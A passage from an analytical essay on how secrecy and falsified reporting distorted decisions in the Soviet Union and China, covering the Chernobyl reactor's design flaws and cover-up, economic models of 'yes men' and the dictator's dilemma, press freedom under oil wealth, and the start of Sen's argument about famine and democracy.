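In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons that split more atoms. Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons so that they split atoms more easily, and water flowing through nearly 1,700 channels carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons. When it boils, steam takes its place and absorbs far fewer, so more atoms split, the power rises and more water boils. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a bubble of steam.

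The size of the effect mattered as much as its direction. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from balance. At zero the power is steady, and above zero it grows. Growth is normally slow enough to control because a small fraction of the neutrons, written β and well under 1 percent, appear only some seconds after an atom splits. If reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, and the power can multiply many times within a second. According to INSAG-7, the IAEA's 1992 report, losing all the cooling water changed reactivity by +4β to +5β in an RBMK with well-used fuel. With fresh fuel the change was −2β, so boiling reduced the power. The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative for both fresh and well-used fuel.

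The other fault was in the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod to keep water out of the space the rod left when operators raised it. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing part had gone far into the top. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in, so at a steady speed it would have taken about three seconds to cover the first 1.25 metres.

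A few rods in this position did little harm, but it was dangerous to fully raise almost all of the 211 rods and then drop them together. The rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the current number and was about 50 metres from the control desk. Operators thought the rule was meant to help them spread the power evenly. They did not know that breaking it strengthened the void effect and could make the shutdown button increase the reactor's power.

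### Who knew, and who did not

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel burst in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and released radioactivity. The secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons and whose institutes had designed the RBMK, set up a commission. Its members understood that the reactor's design had caused the accident. In 1976 experts recommended a smaller void effect, redesigned control rods and a faster shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel, and nobody told the managers of other RBMK stations the real cause. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, testified that he had not known of the earlier accidents, according to Shlyakhter and Wilson's *Chernobyl*.

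The Leningrad accident is a clear example of compartmentalised secrecy. In 1980 a study by the RBMK's design institute listed the reactor's dangerous properties, including a void effect that got worse with fewer rods in the core. The operators at Chernobyl still did not know this in 1986.

On 9 September 1982 a channel ruptured in Chernobyl's unit 1 during a trial run after repairs. The next day the regional head of the KGB reported to Moscow that the accident had not caused high contamination inside the plant and would take about five days to repair (Vakulenko, 1982, *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop of Chernobyl*). His preliminary figures proved too optimistic. NDTV reported in 2021 that files released by Ukraine showed that radiation had escaped and that the authorities had covered it up "to prevent panic and provocative rumours".

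Engineers discovered the fault in the rods by experiment in November and December 1983, while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl unit 4, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science of the RBMK, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

Secrecy explains less of what happened next, which was neglect of a known danger and only partly a failure to pass on information. The chief design engineer did inform the other RBMK stations, and said he intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but he never imposed the limit. Even the limit would have allowed 150 fully raised rods, which could have left the equivalent of only three to five in the core when the operating rules required 15. Engineers had a new rod design ready by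 December 1984, but nobody installed it. INSAG-7 found a widespread belief that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

Cost also played a part. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later led an official Soviet reinvestigation of the accident, told Nuclear Engineering International that economics took priority over safety whenever the two conflicted. The state wanted nuclear power quickly to free up more oil and gas for export, and Soviet factories could make parts for the RBMK more easily than the large pressure vessels its main alternative needed. A fully open industry might still have delayed expensive repairs, but it would have had more difficulty justifying the delay to operators who knew the risk.

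Criticism was also risky inside the institutes. According to a rebuttal of INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International, evidently by Dyatlov, a Kurchatov employee named Ivanov had worked out the true void effect several years before the accident, but his superiors did not believe him. Another employee, Volkov, complained more openly, and they pushed him out on an invalidity pension. Dyatlov was defending himself, so these stories need independent support, but the 1976 recommendations show that such warnings existed.

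### What the KGB could see

The KGB gave Moscow information independently of the nuclear ministries. It had 17 officers and 58 informers at the Chernobyl site, according to the Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua (2026). In February 1976 a factory delivered defective pipes, and the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, sent them for installation instead of returning them. The KGB reported this to the regional Party committee, but defective pipes kept arriving.

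Three years later such complaints reached the Party's Central Committee. In *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant*, Andropov (1979), then head of the KGB, reported that builders of unit 2 had put up pillars as much as 100 millimetres out of line and filled in foundations over damaged waterproofing. He warned that such defects could lead to accidents. The power ministry, which ran the station, replied that the station was "operating successfully" and that the ministry had ordered closer monitoring of construction (ibiblio, *Construction Flaws*).

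In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, another KGB officer, Samoilov (1983), named Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the country's most dangerous nuclear stations because they lacked a protective shell around the reactor and their older units had no emergency cooling. He did not mention the void effect or the rods. Newspapers are right that the Soviet leadership knew Chernobyl was dangerous, but the building defects in these reports did not cause the explosion. An informer on a building site could see a crooked pillar but not a flaw in reactor physics that the designers kept to themselves.

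Bryukhanov also signed off unfinished work as complete, as had happened with the flats in Chelyabinsk. This time the unfinished work was a safety test, meant to show whether a turbine, while slowing down after losing its steam, could still power the cooling pumps. An early attempt had failed, but on 31 December 1983, the last day of the plan year, Bryukhanov certified that all the tests had succeeded, according to the 1987 court verdict cited by WISE International. The staff were still trying to complete the test in 1986, on a reactor full of used fuel, and that attempt ended in the explosion.

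### The Soviet account in Vienna

The staff planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the reactor first ran at half power for about eleven hours. When they reduced the power further, shortly after midnight, it collapsed to 30 megawatts. They raised more control rods to bring it back to 200 megawatts and went ahead. The test began at 1:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the shutdown button, and within about three seconds alarms showed the power rising too fast. Steinberg puts the increase at nearly a thousandfold.

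In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna. The delegation attributed the explosion to an improbable combination of violations by the operators. It acknowledged the void effect but left out the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the explanation plausible and based their first report, INSAG-1, on it.

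Soviet specialists already had a better explanation. Steinberg says that in May and June the Kurchatov Institute examined thirteen possible causes and confirmed only one, in which the descending rods added reactivity and the void effect then added more. The same institute then prepared the report for Vienna. When the Politburo discussed the accident on 3 July, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, attacked the heads of the nuclear industry. Steinberg suspects that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation abroad, but admits he does not know.

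The KGB's instructions support him on one point. Euromaidan Press' *10 things the KGB didn’t want you to know about Chernobyl* describes a list of 26 kinds of information that officials were to keep secret in the summer of 1986, including anything that disclosed the true causes of the accident. Legasov reportedly told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that October, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth." Shlyakhter and Wilson's source for the remark is the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was present.

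Foreign scientists found the gap by calculation. Some could not explain the published rise in power by the void effect alone, so they looked for another source of reactivity and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987. Two years later Steinberg persuaded the nuclear regulator to reopen the investigation. The design institutes refused to give him the reactor's data, but a deputy chairman of the Supreme Court let his team copy the evidence from the criminal trial.

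His commission's findings led the IAEA's advisers to revise most of the charges against the operators:

| Charge made in 1986 | Finding in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, as the rules allowed, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | The rules required this at low power |
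| They disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | They did not |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade it, though the flow through some pumps was too high |
| They had too few rods in the core | True, and far more dangerous than INSAG-1 had recognised |

### How much blame do the operators still bear?

INSAG-7 still treats human error as a major cause and calls some of the operators' actions "most ill judged". When they could not reach 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think, although the reactor was in a very different condition from the one they had planned for. They had also left the emergency cooling off for eleven hours while the reactor ran. Above all, they had raised nearly all the control rods so far that even well-designed rods could not have reduced the power quickly.

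Dyatlov replies that 200 megawatts was a normal power level under the rules, and that he chose it because it was enough for the test. He says operators had no instrument that would have shown the number of rods falling to eight. He also calculates that the seven missing rods changed the void effect by 0.14 percentage points, based on a published estimate that 25 rods change it by 0.5. The void effect was already 2.5 to 3 percent, about twenty times as much.

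The calculation addresses only the part of the criticism that concerns the void effect. Raising the rods also put them in the position from which pressing the shutdown button did the most harm. Dyatlov also claims that not even the designers knew that withdrawing rods strengthened the void effect, but their own 1980 study contradicts this.

The dispute is partly about what the operators could have foreseen. They broke the rule on rods, and if they hadn't, the reactor would probably not have exploded that night. They had reason to expect that breaking the rule would make the reactor hard to control, but not that the emergency shutdown would make it explode. According to Dyatlov, operators at RBMK stations had sometimes seen alarms for rising power just after a shutdown and had dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them. Someone who knew about the Leningrad accident and the rod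 tests might have taken those alarms seriously.

### The first three days

According to La Opinión's *Chernóbil* (2026), Gorbachev learned of an explosion at Chernobyl by telephone at about five in the morning on 26 April, but the caller told him the reactor seemed to be intact. Bryukhanov had reported the same to Vladimir Dolgikh, the Party secretary in charge of energy. In its first written report, the power ministry claimed that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 and that the core was being cooled. Citing health officials, it added that there was no need to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat. These messages appear in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019).

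The KGB in Kyiv sent Moscow radiation measurements that day. Bykhov (1986), in *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP*, reported 20 to 25 microroentgens per second at the station and 4 to 14 in Pripyat, or 14 to 50 milliroentgens per hour in the town. In May, the head of the Soviet weather service, Yuri Izrael, advised that areas above 5 milliroentgens per hour were dangerous to live in. Pripyat had three to ten times that level on the first day. This was a strong reason to move people out, or at least to tell them to stay indoors, though it did not mean that anyone in the town was about to die, since Izrael's threshold was for long-term residence.

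The radiation figures for the station were clearly too low. Some 200 to 300 firefighters soon had acute radiation sickness, which implies doses of at least about 100 roentgens. At the reported 25 microroentgens per second, a dose that large would take more than 1,100 hours. Whoever took the readings had either stayed away from the worst places or used instruments that could not measure such high levels.

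Bryukhanov had strong reasons to play down the damage, but there is evidence that people at the station did not believe the reactor could have exploded. Some operators went into the reactor hall to see what had happened and received fatal doses of radiation. The historian Serhii Plokhy, cited in La Opinión, found that even officials who saw the wreckage from a helicopter about a day later were not yet ready to accept that the reactor had exploded. The false report therefore probably resulted from a mixture of fear, disbelief and ignorance, and the ignorance was partly due to the secrecy about earlier accidents.

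Local officials were also unwilling to act on what they knew. Vladimir Gubarev, a science journalist who visited the area, wrote to the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, but that the local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow. Moscow decided on 27 April to evacuate the town, and the residents left about a day and a half after the explosion. By 29 April Dolgikh was telling the Politburo that the reactor was practically destroyed. The centre had been misled for a day or two, compared with a year or more in the Chinese famine. A government commission had flown to the site on the first day, and nobody could hide the burning reactor from it.

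### How Sweden found out

On the morning of Monday 28 April, a routine check at the Forsmark nuclear station, north of Stockholm, found radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. Within an hour, staff had established that all three of Forsmark's reactors were clean, according to the Laka Foundation's chronology. *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986) reported more contamination outside, on cars and in puddles.

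At midday five employees of the Swedish nuclear inspectorate met to identify the source. One of them recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that they telephoned other Swedish stations and found less contamination there. Those stations lay further west and the wind was blowing from the east, so the dust had probably come from abroad. Laboratory analysis of the isotopes ruled out a ship's reactor. Sweden's defence research institute already ran a network of air samplers to detect nuclear weapons tests, and a meteorologist traced the winds back to the south-western Soviet Union.

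When the Swedish embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities, they denied that there had been an accident, according to Kyiv Post. RFE/RL reports that Soviet nuclear officials said they knew nothing of any incident. Some may have been telling the truth, since few people had access to the reports, but the leadership had already evacuated Pripyat. That evening Soviet television news broadcast a statement of a few sentences, which admitted an accident at Chernobyl and damage to a reactor but gave no radiation levels or advice.

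The historian Volodymyr Viatrovych argued in an interview with the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal that the leadership had counted on hiding the accident completely. The full Politburo first discussed the accident on 28 April, so it might have decided to say something even without the Swedish measurements. But the authorities were still denying the accident a few hours before they announced it, which suggests that the measurements at least forced the timing.

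### May Day in Kyiv

Kyiv, a city of more than two million people about 100 kilometres south of the reactor, held its usual May Day parade. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Dünya bu ihaneti konuşuyor! KGB'nin kan donduran Çernobil arşivi açıldı* puts the crowd at 120,000 and claims that officials knew radiation was peaking. The article is sensational, but KGB files partly support it. Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019) lists a graph of radiation levels in the city from 30 April to 2 May, which shows that someone was measuring them. A KGB officer, Aksenov, noted that strong winds were enlarging the contaminated zone around the station on 1 May, and that officials were discussing whether to evacuate the town of Chernobyl as well. It is less clear how much of this reached the people who decided to hold the parade.

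In December 1987, the American physicist Richard Wilson asked Legasov why the authorities had told the people of Kyiv nothing for several days. Legasov defended the silence, saying that officials should not confuse the public with something they did not yet understand. Shlyakhter and Wilson found this view common among honourable Soviet officials, who feared panic above all.

### What Moscow hid from the public

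From 29 April a special group of Politburo members ran the response, and its secret minutes show what the leaders knew:

| Date in 1986 | What the minutes record |
|---|---|
| 6 May | 3,454 people in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness |
| 8 May | The health ministry has raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases |
| 12 May | 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness |
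| 23 June | Children and pregnant women may return to 237 settlements where the first year's dose should stay below 10 rem |
| 22 August | The state will store contaminated meat, and an attachment advises mixing it with ten times as much clean meat |

Gorbachev first spoke about the accident on television in mid-May, eighteen days after the explosion, and promised that the world would get all the details.

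Alla Yaroshinskaya, the Ukrainian journalist who obtained the minutes, noticed that hospitals began discharging many patients soon after the ministry raised the limits. She infers that officials made patients count as healthy by raising the dose they considered safe. The minutes do not prove this. By 12 May only 3 percent of the people in hospital had symptoms of radiation sickness, down from 11 percent six days earlier, so many of the others may have been there for observation and gone home healthy. Authorities may also have good reasons to accept higher doses in an emergency, when the alternative is to move hundreds of thousands of people. But the Soviet authorities kept the new limits secret, so outsiders could not judge whether those reasons applied.

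The secrecy also corrupted medical records. The state ordered doctors to write "vegetovascular dystonia", a vague Soviet diagnosis for nervous and circulatory complaints, in the files of patients who showed signs of radiation sickness. The KGB files in Euromaidan Press include a warning from a hospital's head physician, Klimenko, that this would later cause confusion over treatment, disability and pensions. Unlike factory managers who invented output to win bonuses, these doctors gave the state false data only because it had ordered them to.

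Some of the secrecy probably did direct harm. The explosion released iodine-131, which collects in milk and then in the thyroid gland, especially in children. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a warning about milk does most good in the first two or three weeks. In early May, private individuals in south-eastern Belarus appealed to children not to drink milk, but the authorities stopped them because they might cause panic. The KGB often locked away physicians' Geiger counters. The United Nations, quoted in La Opinión, considers it very likely that earlier protective measures would have spared people exposure to iodine-131.

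Even the KGB counted people's ignorance of local contamination among the main problems in the affected districts near Kyiv, according to a report of 27 June quoted in Chernobyl History's *The Chernobyl disaster in the KGB documents*. East German secret police files, which Charter97 summarised in 2026, suggest that the leaders in East Berlin also hid what they knew, telling citizens that there was no danger when they had reports of hospital cases and contaminated land.

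The leaders in Moscow received false reports about the reactor for a day or two, then concealed true reports from the public for years. The concealment was their own decision and, like the 1937 census, is a case of suppressed findings.

### How the rest came out

The Soviet government only partly kept Gorbachev's promise of openness. The report its delegation gave to foreigners in Vienna was secret at home. Before the meeting, a member of the delegation had removed about six pages on heavy contamination in Belarus and Russia, far to the north-east of the reactor. He later said that Legasov had told him to, and that Legasov claimed to be following orders. Little more information appeared until March 1989, when glasnost had begun to loosen censorship.

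Yaroshinskaya had been investigating the accident since 1986, and became a member of the Soviet parliament. The deputies received the Politburo group's minutes only after the failed coup of August 1991. That December she saw workers loading the parliament's archives into cars and decided to copy the documents. An official told her to ask permission from the organisation that had classified them, the Communist Party, which the Russian president had already banned. She photocopied them at the newspaper *Izvestia*, then put a copy of one set of minutes back in the safe and kept the original. She published the documents in 1992.

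As with infant mortality, the Soviet government's reputation for hiding bad news also made its true statements hard for foreigners to believe. In early May 1986, American intelligence analysts dismissed the official figure of two deaths as "preposterous", although it was correct for the day of the accident.

### Which health effects remain disputed

The official count of immediate deaths is 31, and few people dispute that radiation killed most of them within months. It is also well established that thyroid cancer rose sharply among people who had been children in the contaminated areas, and scientists attribute much of the rise to iodine-131. Yaroshinskaya quotes a Soviet prosecutor's figures, which imply that about 27,000 children under seven received more than 100 rem to the thyroid. She is wrong that such a dose guarantees cancer, since doctors deliberately give much larger doses to treat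 thyroid disease. Shlyakhter and Wilson made that comparison in the early 1990s, but they were too optimistic in doubting that anyone would find many cases.

Estimates of the total number of other cancers differ enormously because they depend on the assumed effect of very small doses. Shlyakhter and Wilson consider 25,000 people near the reactor who received an average of 43 rem each. Based on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they expect about 500 extra cancers in this group, compared with some 5,000 cancer deaths from other causes. That is roughly one extra cancer for every 2,100 rem of combined dose. Soviet estimates put the combined dose for the whole country at up to 50 million rem. If even tiny doses do harm in proportion to their size, the same ratio gives up to about 24,000 cancers. If very small doses do no harm, the true number is far lower. Counting cases could not settle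 the question, because millions of people in the same population will get cancer anyway. An estimate of about 300 extra cases in Sweden, reported by Kyiv Post, has the same weakness.

The 600,000 "liquidators" who cleaned up the site should be easier to study, since they received larger doses and the state kept records of them, but the records are poor. When a soldier failed to turn up, an officer might make another soldier work a double shift without recording the extra dose. Some scientists who worked inside the ruined reactor reportedly falsified their own records, because anyone who reached the dose limit had to stop. Yaroshinskaya writes of tens of thousands of deaths among liquidators and other victims. Many liquidators have died since 1986, but without reliable dose records it is very hard to say how many the radiation killed.

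## Why can a ruler not simply correct for the lies?

Chinese and Soviet leaders knew that their subordinates exaggerated. Moscow issued a secret decree against false reports in 1946, and in November 1958 Tan Zhenlin lowered the provinces' harvest claims before passing them on to Mao. A ruler who knows that his officials overstate their harvests could try to correct the figures, just as a shopkeeper can keep using scales that read 50 grams too heavy if he subtracts 50 grams each time.

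### Three equal harvests

The shopkeeper's correction works because his scales are always wrong by the same amount. In 1958 Jilin overstated its harvest by about 13 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent and Shandong by 308 percent. If each had grown 100 units of grain, they would have reported about 113, 200 and 408. A government that assumed everyone had doubled the truth would halve all three reports. It would be right about Sichuan and badly wrong about the other two:

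| Province | Real harvest | Report | Report halved | Report scaled to the true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jilin | 100 | 113 | 57 | 47 |
| Sichuan | 100 | 200 | 100 | 83 |
| Shandong | 100 | 408 | 204 | 170 |

In the last column, the government somehow knows that the three provinces grew 300 units in total and shrinks every report in proportion to match. Its national total is now correct. But if it takes 30 percent of each corrected harvest, Shandong hands over 51 of its 100 units and Jilin only 14. If each province needs 60 units to feed its people, Shandong starves while Jilin has 26 to spare. Any relief goes to Jilin, which appears to have had the worst harvest.

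Discounting also encourages more lying. Once officials expect Beijing to halve their figures, they know that an honest report of 100 will be read as 50, so an official who harvested 100 must report 200 to get full credit. If honest officials start to exaggerate in self-defence, and ambitious ones exaggerate more to stay ahead, last year's discount will be too small.

A ruler may not know which way to correct. Provincial leaders exaggerated harvests to impress Beijing, but villages facing a levy had good reason to hide grain. A report of 100 could come from a harvest of 80 or of 120. When the levy in Guangshan fell short, officials could therefore accuse the peasants of hiding grain without sounding absurd.

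Soviet factory reports were hard to correct for a different reason. Directors earned their bonus at 100 percent of the plan, so those who had built 60, 80 and 99 of their 100 planned tractors all had reason to report 100. If they did, a planner who knew the usual amount of padding could still estimate the output of the whole industry, but he could not tell from three identical reports which factory to investigate or which customer would not get its full order.

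### The yes-man

The best-known economic model of this problem is about firms. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how workers come to agree with their supervisors when the supervisor's judgement decides their pay. In Robin Hanson's account of the model, *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias, a boss hires a worker to estimate some quantity. The estimate is more accurate if the worker works hard, but nobody will ever learn the true figure. The boss can compare the estimate only with his own rougher opinion, so he pays more when the two are close. This makes the worker take more care, since a careful estimate is more likely to be near the boss's opinion. But the worker can also earn the money by finding out what the boss thinks and matching it.

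An official might flatter his boss by reporting a figure halfway between his own count and what he thinks the boss believes. If he counts a harvest of 100 and correctly guesses that the boss believes it is 180, he reports 140. A boss who understands what the official is doing can still recover the official's count despite the flattery, by doubling 140 and subtracting his own 180 to get 100.

Most officials, however, have to guess what the boss believes from hints. One who thinks the boss believes 160 reports 130, and the boss works back to 80. Another, who thinks the boss believes 200, reports 150, and the boss works back to 120. Over many officials these errors cancel out, so the boss's information is less precise than honest officials would have given him, but not biased in either direction. Fan and colleagues describe this as Prendergast's result, and it is the rational ruler's best answer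 to the puzzle.

If Beijing had behaved like this boss, it would have been unsure about the 1958 harvest but as likely to guess too low as too high. Instead, even Tan's worst case was nearly twice the real harvest. He would have had to cut that year's highest forecast by 62 percent to reach the true figure, but his worst case cut it by only 29 percent.

Chinese officials also differed somewhat from the worker in the model, who moves his report towards the boss's opinion but has no reason to go past it. The officials were competing with one another, so they tried to exceed what their superiors expected, and some provinces exaggerated far more than others.

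Prendergast also finds that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because workers then have less reason to lie. Stalin's use of Gosplan, which was not held responsible for output, fits this quite well. He also finds that bosses with yes-men are likely to centralise decisions. China did the reverse in 1958, when it let the provinces manage most of their own grain.

### Bosses who make their opinions known

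Hanson objects that real bosses do not act like the one in the model. A boss who wanted honest estimates would hide his opinion as long as possible and keep his workers from conferring. Most bosses with yes-men do the opposite. Mao announced what he expected, and the newspapers told every county what the others had claimed.

Hanson offers two explanations. A boss may want to show that he dominates his subordinates, or he may have a boss of his own who will think him a fool if his subordinates disagree. The second explanation fits officials in the middle of a hierarchy, but not Mao, who had nobody above him. A provincial leader whose counties reported poor harvests would have looked incompetent or disloyal to Beijing, so it helped him if the counties knew what to report.

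The economist Andrea Prat shows that a boss can be worse off for seeing a subordinate's actions as well as their results, because this can encourage the subordinate to conform. During the Leap, the Party told peasants to plant crops much closer together than usual. A village leader who expected this to fail could have ignored the order if his superiors had seen only the harvest. But they could easily check the spacing of his plants, and the true harvest was easy to disguise, so following the order was safer.

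Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a boss does not have to choose between effort and honesty, because a well-designed contract can secure both. That may help a firm, but a contract is useful only if the worker trusts the boss to keep it. According to a review of Ronald Wintrobe's work on dictatorship from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, nobody can easily punish a dictator who breaks his promises. In the spring of 1957 the Chinese leadership invited people to criticise the Party, and that summer it began labelling the critics as rightists. After that, an official had little reason to believe any promise that he could speak freely.

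*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001), a libertarian reply, argues that the problem is much worse in government than in business, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. The Chinese and Soviet cases support the part about governments. But bankruptcy can come very late. Fan and colleagues mention that Richard Fuld, head of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, fired two dissenting chief risk managers before the bank collapsed in September 2008. The market corrected Lehman's mistake only by destroying the bank during a worldwide financial crisis.

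### A ruler who wants to believe

Fan and colleagues think Mao failed to discount the reports properly because of wishful thinking. He knew the reports were exaggerated but badly underestimated by how much, and he thought some competition over record harvests was good for morale.

The boss in Prendergast's model knows that agreement is partly something he has paid for. A ruler who forgets this treats his own opinion, when it comes back to him in a report, as fresh evidence. Let *x* be the true harvest and *b* the ruler's belief about it. Officials report a mixture of the two, with weight *w* on the truth:

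*r* = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*b*

If the ruler takes the report at face value and moves his belief halfway towards it, his error shrinks by only a fraction *w*/2 each year. If he starts out believing the harvest is 180 when it is really 100, his error is 80. With *w* at one half, it falls to 60 after a year, 45 after two and about 34 after three. If officials are more frightened and *w* is only one tenth, it is still about 69 after three years. If *w* is zero, it stays at 80.

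The calculation is only an illustration, but something similar seems to have happened in 1960. After a second very bad harvest, some local officials began to report modest falls in output. A ruler who knew they were softening bad news would have read a modest fall as a large one, but Beijing reduced procurement only slightly and sent no relief.

Wishful thinking can also spread from leaders to subordinates, until the subordinates have no better information to hide. Fan and colleagues cite research by Cheng, Raina and Xiong on Wall Street employees who worked in securitisation, the business of turning mortgages into tradable investments. At the height of the American housing bubble in the mid-2000s, most of them were buying homes for themselves rather than selling. They evidently did not expect a crash, so a boss who persuaded them to speak frankly would still have heard that prices were safe.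 But many officials in China did know the truth, including those who faked the weighing in Guangxi.

To correct the provincial reports, Mao needed somebody to tell him which provinces were lying and by how much. The people best placed to do this were the economic planners, the more cautious provincial leaders and colleagues senior enough to speak to him directly. By the autumn of 1959 he had punished men in all three groups. This deprived him of more than their advice, because anyone else who offered a correction now appeared to be taking their side.

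### The dictator's dilemma

On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the ruler of Romania, addressed a crowd that the Communist Party had assembled in Bucharest. Tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered him in 1968 when he condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but this time people jeered, and television footage shows his astonishment. Soldiers shot him and his wife four days later. He had a large secret police force with informers across the country, yet he apparently did not know how much people hated him.

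Wintrobe, an economist, described the problem in 1998 in a chapter called *The Dictator's Dilemma*, which has the same title as the study of Stalin's plan failures. A dictator cannot use his power to find out whether his subjects genuinely support him. The more they fear him, the less willing they are to criticise him, so the less he knows about the opposition he faces. If he responds with more repression, he learns even less.

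*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) develops the idea in a formal model. When repression is severe enough, the opposition cannot tell how unpopular the ruler is either. This may protect him, since people who think they are alone are less likely to rebel. But because he cannot tell whether a threat is real, he risks either sending out his police and soldiers needlessly or holding them back when he needs them. Elections with limited competition can help him by revealing some of the discontent under controlled conditions. He may then want either more or less repression than Wintrobe's argument suggests, depending on how easily he can build up his forces.

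Wintrobe was writing about political support, but fear can hide a bad harvest in the same way. His dilemma implies that Beijing would know less as it punished more people, and this is roughly what happened between 1957 and 1959. It also helps explain why Mao turned for information in 1960 to his bodyguards, whose careers did not depend on the harvest.

The Soviet record fits less well. Stalin was far more repressive than his successors, yet his statisticians gave him the true census count in 1937 and suffered terribly for it. The big wave of plan fraud came around 1960, under Khrushchev, when the Party rarely punished false reporting with more than a transfer. Managers then lied mostly to get bonuses and promotion, and a ruler doesn't remove those motives by becoming less frightening. There was much less fraud in Kirov, where the boss terrified his subordinates, than in Riazan under the more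 protective Larionov.

### Why some dictators allow a freer press

A ruler can also use an outside source of information, such as a free press, but then the public learns about failures too. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, 2009) treats this as a choice between better government and greater safety for the dictator. A free press exposes lazy or corrupt officials, so he can reward and punish them more accurately, but it also shows citizens how badly he governs, which makes a revolt more likely.

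A simplified version with invented numbers shows why oil matters. Suppose a dictator earns 60 from the ordinary economy if he censors the press, which leaves his officials unsupervised, and 100 if a free press keeps them honest. A free press also gives him a one-in-ten chance of losing power and getting nothing. Without oil, he gets 60 under censorship and an average of 90 with a free press, so he allows the press. If he also receives 500 from oil, however badly his officials work, he gets 560 under censorship and an average of 540 (nine-tenths of 600) with a free press, so he censors. The two choices are equally good when the oil is worth 300.

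To test the theory, Egorov and colleagues compare countries over time, allowing for lasting differences between them. They find that the press is less free where there is more oil, and that the relationship is especially strong in countries that are not democracies. The relationship holds when they control for income, level of democracy and size of government. This supports the prediction about oil but is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation, because oil could reduce press freedom in other ways. Oil money also pays for police and for subsidies that keep people quiet, and a dictator who no longer needs to tax his citizens may care less about what they think. The results also do not show that dictators with a freer press were better informed.

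China is a difficult case for the theory. In 1958 it produced very little oil and depended heavily on its farms, so its leaders had much to gain from knowing what local officials were doing. Yet they kept complete control of the press. They may have done so because they thought the risk of revolt was too high. This is consistent with the events of 1957, when they invited criticism, partly to expose bad officials, and stopped it within weeks when people began to question the Party's right to rule.

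The Soviet timing fits better. World oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74, greatly increasing Soviet export earnings, and the government stopped publishing infant mortality soon afterwards. Prices fell by about half in 1986, as Gorbachev was beginning glasnost. Two dates are not much evidence, especially as the infant mortality rate was embarrassing and Gorbachev had other reasons for openness, including Chernobyl. But he did want newspapers to expose officials who were obstructing his reforms. They later exposed the Party's own past too, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

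## Do elections and a free press prevent famine?

The Indian economist and Nobel laureate Amartya Sen argues that people are far safer from famine where the press is free and the government can lose an election. A dictator can silence newspapers that embarrass him, and he never has to face the voters. Sen's *Insurance Against Famine*, published in October 1998, states that famine has never struck an independent country with regular elections, opposition parties and newspapers free to question the government. The Bengal famine of 1943, which Sen saw as a child, killed about three million people under British rule.

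One clear exception would refute this as a claim about all of history. Sen's explanation of why democracies should avoid famine could still be largely right even if there were a few exceptions.

### How the claim developed

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), his best-known book on the subject, Sen argued that people starve when they lose the means to get food, which can happen even when the country has plenty. The book does not discuss democracy or the press, as Rubin (2008) notes in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*. Sen linked famine to politics in 1982, in a lecture in New Delhi and then in an essay for The New York Review of Books. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), written with the economist Jean Drèze, distinguishes famine (acute starvation and a sharp rise in deaths) from chronic hunger, in which people eat too little year after year.

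Sen worded the claim differently in two works from 1999. His essay *Democracy as a Universal Value* says that "no substantial famine has ever occurred in any independent and democratic country" with a relatively free press. His book *Development as Freedom* omits the word "substantial" and refers to a "functioning democracy". A food crisis that killed a thousand people in a democracy would therefore contradict the book but perhaps not the essay.

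The word "independent" matters too. Britain was a democracy in 1943, but the people starving in Bengal could not vote out the government in London.

### The information effect and the incentive effect

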